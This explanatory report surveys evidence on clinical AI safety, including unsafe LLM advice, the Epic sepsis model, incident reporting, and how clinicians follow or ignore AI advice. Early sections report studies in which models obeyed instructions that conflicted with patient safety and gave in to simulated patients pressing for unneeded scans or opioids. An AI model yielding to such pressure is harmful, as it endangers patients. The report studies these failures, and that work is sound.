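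Other samples give lower figures. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises a test by Draelos and colleagues in which older models, including GPT-4o, gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a live trial in which experts reviewed 1,000 LLM outputs that came with a red alert and rated 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. That sample excludes cases where the software should have raised an alert but didn't.

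### Unsafe instructions and unstable answers

A model that gives good advice in response to a neutral question may give dangerous advice when the request pushes it that way. A team led by Mount Sinai studied this by testing 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 601 cases (*Communications Medicine*, September 2026). Of these cases, 501 were variants of 50 invented scenarios and 100 came from a database of real hospital records.

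UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced harmful AI choices* describes a test in which researchers gave 20 AI models instructions that conflicted with a patient's safety. One instruction, for example, was to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload. The researchers sometimes presented such a request as urgent or as a supervisor's order. The model then chose between four actions, such as obeying, continuing the monitoring or asking a clinician for help. Without a safety reminder, 16.6% of the choices were potentially harmful. A brief reminder in the prompt lowered this to 10.1%, and it helped in 19 of the 20 models.

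The study does not estimate clinical risk in deployed systems, a limit stated in the paper, according to Market Business News. The models picked from prepared options, and the researchers deliberately chose unsafe instructions, so a hospital can't conclude that one in ten of its own model's answers will be harmful. A reminder is easy to try, but it leaves most of the problem in place.

Patients can sway a model too. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 20 LLMs for care they didn't need, across 1,875 encounters. The models' rates of giving in ranged from 0% to 100%. They agreed to unnecessary scans (38.8%) more often than to opioids (25.0%). A model's general capability poorly predicted how well it resisted, so hospitals have to test resistance to patient pressure directly. A clinician's stated opinion can also sway a model.

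LLMs may also answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. The Mount Sinai team ran every combination ten times, and in 80.4% of these groups of ten answers, all ten fell in the same category. In the rest, the category changed, sometimes from safe to harmful. The team also shuffled the options, so some of the changes may have come from their order rather than from chance.

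A single test run can easily miss an unstable answer. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question 5% of the time. One run has a 95% chance of looking safe, and even ten runs have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of all looking safe.

Small changes in wording also matter. Wu and colleagues rewrote each of their cases in ten ways that a specialist had judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as adding an old illness to the patient's history. Every model did worse on the rewritten cases.

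### Differences between patient groups

Software can be accurate on average and still fail a particular group of patients. It may have had few examples of them to learn from, or its developers may have trained it to predict the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found the second problem in a program used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted future spending as a stand-in for illness, and the US health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised their share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

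LLMs can pick up such patterns from their training text. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a test of nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. The clinical details stayed the same, but the models sometimes changed their advice on how urgently to see the patient, which tests to order and whether to assess the patient's mental health. A hospital can copy this method without knowing the right answer to every case, since it only has to check whether the advice changes. However, the method can't detect advice that is equally bad for everyone.

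### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes the electronic record software that many US hospitals use, offered them a sepsis score that ran inside the software. Epic developed the score on records from three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was proprietary, so outsiders had little published evidence to check, and hospitals commonly switch on such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

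In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, meaning it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 83%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about 7% of stays involved sepsis. These figures give a positive predictive value of 12%, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The model also added little to what the clinicians had already noticed. It flagged a patient whom they had not treated promptly with antibiotics in only 183 (7%) of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

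Epic objected that the researchers had tested the model without the tuning a hospital should do. Tuning the threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases, but it could not have changed the area under the curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Results at other hospitals were mostly similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an average of 0.65. Almost all the variation in the results reflected real differences between the sites rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the result at any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

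The timing of the scores explains part of this range. A patient's score may rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered tests or antibiotics, so a study that counts those late scores overstates how well the model detects sepsis before doctors do. When Kamran and colleagues (2024) excluded scores recorded after clinicians had recognised the illness, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

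Hospitals also differ in their patients, their practices and the quality of their data, as *Transforming sepsis management* explains. Suppose one hospital measures lactate only when a doctor is worried. A model trained there may treat the test itself as a sign of sepsis, and it will then raise many false alarms at a hospital that measures lactate in every feverish patient.

The same thing can happen within a hospital when practice changes, a problem researchers call drift. In April 2020, the University of Michigan turned off its Epic sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms.

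Epic later released a second version and, as the news site STAT reported in 2022, advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The multicentre study tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement over the first version. But performance varied a lot between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, most of them false. The researchers recommend that every hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

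### Five checks, in order

**Testing on local records** comes first because it is cheap and puts no patient at risk. The hospital runs the tool on past cases and compares its output with what happened. This would have revealed the Epic model's weakness before any nurse saw an alert. To test an LLM, the hospital asks clinicians to agree on the right answers to a set of local cases, then runs each case several times and with different patient backgrounds.

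Accuracy is hard to measure in small groups of patients at this stage. If the tool catches 16 of 20 sepsis cases in one ethnic group, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. A test on old records can also overstate the tool's accuracy, because the records may contain results that weren't yet available when the clinician had to decide.

In a **silent trial**, the tool runs on live patients but nobody treating them sees the output. The trial can expose faults in the live data, such as laboratory results that arrive two hours late, and it gives a realistic count of how many alerts each ward would get. It is also the hospital's last chance to measure accuracy before the alerts affect patients' outcomes. Once staff act on the alerts, some patients who would have deteriorated recover because they were treated, which makes their alerts look false.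 Because clinicians don't see the output, a silent trial can't show how they will respond to it.

**Simulation with planted errors** fills that gap. Clinicians work through invented cases in which the hospital has made some of the AI's advice wrong, and the hospital counts how often they follow the wrong advice. This estimates the retention rate, which a hospital can't easily get any other way. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones, including omissions, or the exercise will measure the wrong skill. Even then, participants who know they are in a simulation may check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift. Simulation also can't show how often the software makes such errors.

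The fourth step is **staged release**, in which one ward or clinic uses the tool before the others. Staff find practical problems, such as alerts sent to a nurse whose shift has ended, and the hospital can stop before they spread. Most rare harms will go unnoticed at this stage because too few patients are involved. If 300 patients are treated without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of patients. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a serious incident.

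Two guidelines set out what researchers should report from live studies. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale evaluations and calls for details of how clinicians used the system, what errors occurred and what the developers changed during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials and calls for the software version, a description of how it fitted into people's work and an analysis of its errors. Without these details, a hospital can't easily judge whether a study's results apply to its own setting. Both guidelines concern reporting and set no standard of performance, so following one doesn't make a tool safe.

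**Monitoring for drift** continues for as long as the tool is in use. A sudden jump in the share of patients who trigger an alert, or in missing data, can warn of a change within days. Accuracy takes longer to check because someone has to review individual cases. The reviewed sample should include patients without an alert, or the hospital will never count the cases the software missed. Monitoring often misses slow changes and problems in small groups.

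A vendor's update can bring back a problem that the hospital has already ruled out. UA.News reports that the Mount Sinai researchers propose automating the safety tests and repeating them after every model update. Repeating the same tests works well for planted falsehoods and unsafe instructions because the right response doesn't change between versions.

### What incident reports record

The main US record of harm from medical devices is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports from manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients. Babic and colleagues (2025) examined its reports on about 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. The scarcity of reports on the other devices doesn't show that they were safe, because the database has no good way to record problems such as drift, and the person reporting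 may not know that the device uses AI.

Recalls are a second source of information about faults. A study in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall means that the maker or the FDA found a fault, but not necessarily that the fault injured anyone.

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were injured. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused the injuries.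 The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't settle whether the AI was responsible, because surgeons may also have used the system more often or become more willing to report problems, and nobody knows how many operations went well. The FDA warns that MAUDE, its database of these reports, can't establish how often a device causes harm, or whether it caused the harm in a particular report.

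Errors of omission are the hardest to trace. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, describe a radiologist who overlooks a lung nodule after the software returned "no findings". The incident record shows a doctor's oversight and doesn't mention the AI. Karraz and Shahin argue that such cases are largely invisible to current reporting systems. They have not tested this, but it is plausible. The benchmark by Wu and colleagues also suggests that omissions make up most of the severe errors in LLM advice.

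General chatbots are even harder to investigate. 24 Chasa's *Учени сигнализират*, a Bulgarian news report, describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut down on chloride, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalised with hallucinations and paranoia. He couldn't recover the conversation, so his doctors never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. A hospital can avoid this problem with its own tools by storing the prompt, the output and the model version for every patient, including those for whom the software raised no alert.

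## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Nobody has a good figure for real wards, so the evidence comes from experiments that include deliberately wrong advice, and these find high rates. The most direct count comes from an experiment in which Swedish doctors and medical students who had correctly diagnosed an eardrum abandoned their answer 54% of the time after software suggested a wrong one.

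### Wrong labels on mammograms

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

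Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

These figures compare images with right advic​e to images with wrong advice and include no unaided reading, so the gap between 80% and 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% alone (an invented figure), the right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

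Sánchez points out that the planted error rate, 30% of the last 40 images, is far above that of software in clinical use. If the inexperienced group responded in the same way to a system that was wrong in 5% of cases, the group's overall accuracy would be about 77%, compared with 62% at the planted rate. But radiologists who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them, so in practice clinicians could follow a larger share of the errors, though there would be fewer of them.

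The AI was also simulated, so the wrong categories may not resemble the mistakes real software makes, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, including very experienced ones, but it does not estimate how many missed cancers or false alarms this causes in routine screening.

### Counting the changed answers

Unlike the mammography experiment, a Swedish study also had participants read the images without AI. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students. Participants classified each ear as normal, acutely infected, or containing fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with probabilities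 from a fictitious AI, which was right about 18 of the images and wrong about three.

On those three images, accuracy fell from 41% before participants saw the AI's advice to 25% after. Of the 322 answers that were right at first, participants kept 148 (46%) and changed 174 to a wrong answer. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, since people change their minds on a second look. Participants also changed a wrong answer to the right one 44 times, against the AI's advice.

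The three images were also harder than the rest. Without help, participants got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the others, and felt less sure of their answers. That probably made participants easier to mislead. The setup is still partly realistic, because real software may also make its mistakes on difficult images.

Although the participants followed some bad advice, their overall accuracy rose from 64% without the AI to 75% with it, because its advice on the other 18 images was right. Someone who had copied the AI every time would have scored 86%.

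### Does experience protect clinicians?

Two smaller studies also compared clinicians by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels as an aneurysm. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians and trainees read written records of children and decided whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. Software highlighted relevant behaviours in half of the records and suggested a decision, which was sometimes wrong.

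| Task | What the figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Correct ratings with right and with wrong advice | 80% and 20% | 82% and 46% |
| Eardrums | Correct answers before and after wrong advice | 35% and 17% | 56% and 36% |
| Brain scans | Scans rated normal without AI and with a false AI mark | 63% and 23% | 63% and 63% |
| Autism records | Correct decisions with right and with wrong advice | 69% and 0% | 56% and 67% |

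When the advice was wrong, the most experienced clinicians did better than the least experienced in every row, but they weren't always harder to mislead. Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead their most experienced physicians, but the study's accuracy figures don't fit this well. On the three misleading images, physicians with at least 11 years of experience lost 20 points and medical students lost 18, so the experienced physicians still did better mainly because they were more accurate to begin with.

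The brain-scan result is more encouraging, because the very experienced readers rated as many scans normal with the false marks as without them. However, each percentage for that task comes from only 30 readings.

The autism result is the weakest, although it looks the most dramatic. The 0% is based on four decisions by trainees and the 67% on six by fully trained clinicians. One of the two records with wrong advice also contained a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism. The trained clinicians did better with wrong advice than with right advice. Leroy and colleagues suggest that they were usefully sceptical, but chance is a more likely explanation than skill.

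### Physicians trained to check AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and *NEJM AI* later published it.

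Under the protocol *Trust or Verify?* (2025), each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their ordinary references and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, got the model's unaltered recommendations. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The protocol called for errors that were subtle and clinically significant but that trained doctors could identify.

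Three physicians who didn't know each participant's group scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis, much as in the GPT-4 diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

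The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, including the three without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. The average also includes physicians who never looked at the advice. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. However, the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the difference comes from help that the physicians given wrong advice missed, as in the mammography experiment.

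The trial shows that physicians who have taken such a course can still follow bad advice. Sánchez notes that it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In a later trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different safeguard, a nudge built into the task, which raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

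### Is bad advice from a machine any worse?

In a reply to the first trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu wrote that any wrong information, including a colleague's mistaken opinion, has this sort of effect on a diagnosis. They argue that how closely a physician checks AI should depend on how well it performs compared with the physician.

The trial can't refute the first point, because all the wrong advice in it came from ChatGPT, but other evidence supports it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

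A stronger test would randomly assign physicians to three groups. One would get a wrong diagnosis labelled as AI advice, another the same diagnosis in the same words labelled as a colleague's, and the third no advice. If accuracy fell equally under both labels, clinicians would have a general problem with bad advice, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for it. If accuracy fell further under the AI label, the label itself would explain part of the drop. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) reports a survey of 372 Danish primary care physicians in which an equally accurate signal was presented as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test for urinary infection. The survey examined how much weight physicians give to each signal, not how they respond to planted errors.

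Researchers could test the second point by telling physicians how accurate the adviser is and varying that figure. A physician who is right in 75% of cases should check an adviser who is right in 60% much more closely than one who is right in 95%.

An AI system that is right in 95% of cases may still get one rare disease wrong nearly every time, and it will repeat that mistake for every physician who uses it. A colleague's mistaken belief usually affects far fewer patients. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test AI more thoroughly than they would check a colleague's opinion, even if the individual physician doesn't need to treat AI advice differently from a colleague's.

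### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians on a ward often see how their patients do, which ought to help them notice when an AI system is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether it does in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians.

Each participant saw 60 patients with an invented disease, deciding for each in turn whether to give a new drug and then seeing whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

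Participants followed the labels in both experiments. They treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others in the first experiment, and 78% and 37% in the second. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating in the first experiment was 50 (70 minus 20), but participants gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In the second experiment the correct rating was 0, but they gave 67.6 and 47.2.

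Following the labels made it harder to discover that they were wrong. A physician who treated 89% of 30 patients left only about three untreated, too few to show how patients do without the drug. The ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many participants may have ignored the untreated patients.

The participants' mistake in the first experiment is forgivable. They treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and recovery rates in groups that small can easily differ by 15 or 20 percentage points by chance. A physician who began by assuming that the labels meant something had little reason to drop the idea. Believing in the useless drug in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because the average participant left about 25 patients untreated and they recovered as often as the treated ones.

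Every participant was told that the labels came from AI, so the experiments can't show that AI had a special influence. In an earlier study of ordinary internet users, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern without presenting the labels as AI-based. In the one experiment that measured participants' attitudes towards AI, those attitudes made no detectable difference. Both results fit Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that the source matters less than the advice. The task was also very artificial, because participants knew nothing about each patient except the label and had no reason to think the AI was experimental.

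### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians give mixed reasons for following AI advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, their reasons were split about equally between the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Changing a category because the AI pointed out something overlooked isn't automation bias, since the resident looked at the image again.

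**Saved effort** is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Checking takes work, and a clinician who trusts the software can skip some of it. Researchers tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This is consistent with saved effort, but the researchers measured how the readers looked at the images without controlling it, so it is unclear whether readers missed cancers because they looked less or looked less because nothing had caught their attention.

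**A run of correct answers** may make clinicians less careful. Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who come to trust an AI system could start "mindlessly following" it, Health Imaging reports. Their experiment gave every participant ten correct suggestions first, so it can't show what difference those made. Participants in the eardrum study got no such introduction and still abandoned more than half of their right answers. People can therefore follow wrong advice without first seeing a long run of good advice, though such a run may well make the problem worse.

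**Fluent wording**, a common explanation for over-reliance on LLMs, can't explain the mammography result, because the advice there was only a category. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a direct test of fluent explanations. When the AI was wrong, these explanations cut accuracy by about 21% among participants who weren't physicians, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced doctors did. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice from an LLM, but that trial didn't vary the wording, so something else may have misled them.

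Time pressure is a plausible reason clinicians follow wrong advice, but these experiments did not test it, because Qazi and colleagues gave every physician the same 75 minutes and Hedman and colleagues showed every photograph for 30 seconds. Giving a randomly chosen half of the participants twice as long would be an easy way to find out how much time pressure matters.

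## Why do clinicians pass over AI advice that is right?

The doctors and students in the eardrum study followed a lot of wrong advice, but they also passed over a lot of right advice. On the 18 photographs that the software got right, they were wrong 33% of the time without its advice and, judging from their overall scores, about 17% of the time with it. Right advice therefore removed only about half of their errors.

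That experiment offered one suggestion per picture. On a ward, advice often arrives as a stream of warnings, most of which don't matter.

### How alerts teach people to ignore them

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from 2025, describes a large academic medical centre whose new system showed clinicians an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later check found that 92% of them were clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. Dismissing the rest is sensible, but the habit makes clinicians likely to dismiss one of those four as well.

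In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) separate two possible causes of alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, a busy clinician has too little attention to sort useful alerts from useless ones. In desensitisation, seeing the same alert repeatedly dulls the clinician's response to it. Overload calls for fewer alerts in total, while desensitisation calls for fewer repeats.

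A study of British hospital nurses suggests that the number of alerts matters. Nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. However, the nurses rated their own vigilance, and wards with many alerts probably differ in other ways too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from ward monitors, and in some of them staff switched the alarms off.

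Clinicians may not act on a correct alert if it comes at the wrong time. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that they open a chart with a specific goal, so they dismiss a reminder at that moment to update the patient's resuscitation status. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a patient's home medicines that physicians can't yet act on if they enter the process before the pharmacists have finished their part.

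### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they should

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. Reviewers who checked the patients' charts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

Those ranges are too wide to be very useful. The kind of alert explains part of the spread. One of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. The last column below shows the share of all alerts that clinicians overrode without good reason, calculated by multiplying the study's figures.

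| Alert about | Overrides | Overrides judged appropriate | Unjustified overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often. They were usually right to override the allergy alerts but usually wrong to override the kidney alerts, so a hospital can't tell from its override rate alone whether its clinicians or its alerts are at fault. Results at other hospitals were quite different, and for drug interactions the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across the studies. Most of these alerts followed hand-written rules, so AI alerts may do better or worse.

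An override isn't always a rejection, either. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, physicians overrode a blood-pressure alert 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". Some surely picked the quickest option, but repeating a doubtful measurement before changing a drug is a good use of the alert.

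Sometimes the clinician knows something that the alert leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes make them clear certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only 4% otherwise. They presumably reasoned that the patient had tolerated the drug, but that is weak reassurance if the new prescription is longer or the dose is higher. Acceptance was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so clinicians don't inevitably tire of an alert.

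### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Alert fatigue can't explain what happened in the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Its 227 professional radiologists saw no stream of alerts and had no time limit. (The study by Yu and colleagues of differences between radiologists used data from the same experiment.)

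The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, seeing each X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and it gave a probability for each abnormality. The radiologists then gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some read each patient's X-ray only once. Others read the same X-rays with and without AI, which let the researchers measure how much the AI changed each radiologist's judgments. Five chest specialists supplied the reference answers, so "accurate" here means close to expert opinion, which may be wrong.

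The AI, CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI and the radiologists would have done slightly better, with an area under the curve of 0.88 compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4%.

The radiologists took the AI's advice into account, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to its own. Most of them did not distrust it. They had studied 50 example cases beforehand, and only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate. The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but got worse when it gave a middling probability.

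Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The first is **automation neglect**, which means giving the AI too little weight compared with one's own reading. Their model works in odds, where a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common such an AI output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Someone who used all the evidence would give their own estimate and the AI's evidence a weight of 1 each, instead of 0.88 and 0.26. Suppose a radiologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's evidence has a strength of 8. With full weights, the odds become 1/4 × 8 = 2, which is a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 34%.

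Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of its value, but does no harm by itself. A radiologist who moves a quarter of the way towards the right answer is still closer to it than one who doesn't move at all.

The harm comes from the second error, **signal dependence neglect**, which means treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it is based on the same image the clinician has seen. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it because of a faint shadow on the X-ray. Someone who hasn't seen the X-ray has reason to worry. A radiologist who has already examined the shadow and judged it harmless learns much less from the 30%, and would be counting the shadow twice by raising their own estimate. Radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates, on average, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%,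 although combining the evidence correctly would have meant lowering them.

So a radiologist can underuse the AI overall and still be misled by it. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would reduce underuse but might make them easier to mislead.

The exact weights are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the model used to estimate them. Radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.25 or 0.26 in two of the models and 0.53 in another, always well below the weight they gave their own reading. The weights are also averages over all the radiologists, 48% of whom did improve with AI. A separate experiment on belief updating, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found automation neglect.

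### The tool that doctors stopped opening

Clinicians can also pass over good advice by never asking for it. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several LLMs. The four-week trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, and only one unit had the tool.

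Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Within each shift, the odds that a doctor would open the tool also fell by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%) with every additional hour at work. A doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

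Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but the numbers would look much the same if the department filled up during the shift, or if doctors had learned which patients the tool was useful for. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it. The tool also made little measurable difference to the department. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, which could be chance. Some of the tool's answers may have been appropriate but told doctors nothing new.

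MARS-ED, a randomised trial of a risk score in another emergency department, supports this last explanation. ReachMD reports that the score predicted deaths better, but admissions and length of stay were similar with and without it. The score matched the physician's expectation in 46.8% of cases, so in those cases the physician had no reason to change anything. The trial was too small to rule out modest benefits.

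Advice that arrives after the decision has the same problem. The Epic sepsis score, for example, sometimes rose only after a doctor had ordered tests.

### Mistakes, local evidence and control

People can become less willing to use a tool after seeing it make a mistake. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't watched. This held even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The participants weren't clinicians treating patients, so the size of the effect in hospitals is unclear.

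Such a reaction is more reasonable when the mistake comes early. Suppose a doctor thinks a new tool is equally likely to be a good one that errs in 5% of cases or a poor one that errs in 20%. If it gets the first case wrong, the doctor should be 80% sure that it is the poor one. If the same mistake follows 20 correct answers, the doctor should be 89% sure that it is the good one. A hospital that tests the tool on its own patients and shows staff the results gives them that record of correct answers before they start using it.

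Physicians say they want this sort of evidence. In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026), 88% called validation of safety and efficacy important for adopting AI. The survey reached nearly 1,700 physicians, according to eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026).

In the same survey, 85% wanted to be consulted about AI in their practice or to be responsible for adopting it. That fits the idea that doctors reject AI to protect their professional identity, but they may equally want to keep bad software out. Researchers could test this better by giving doctors equally accurate advice that either leaves the decision to them or appears to take it away, and comparing how often they follow it. Fear of lawsuits may also play a part.

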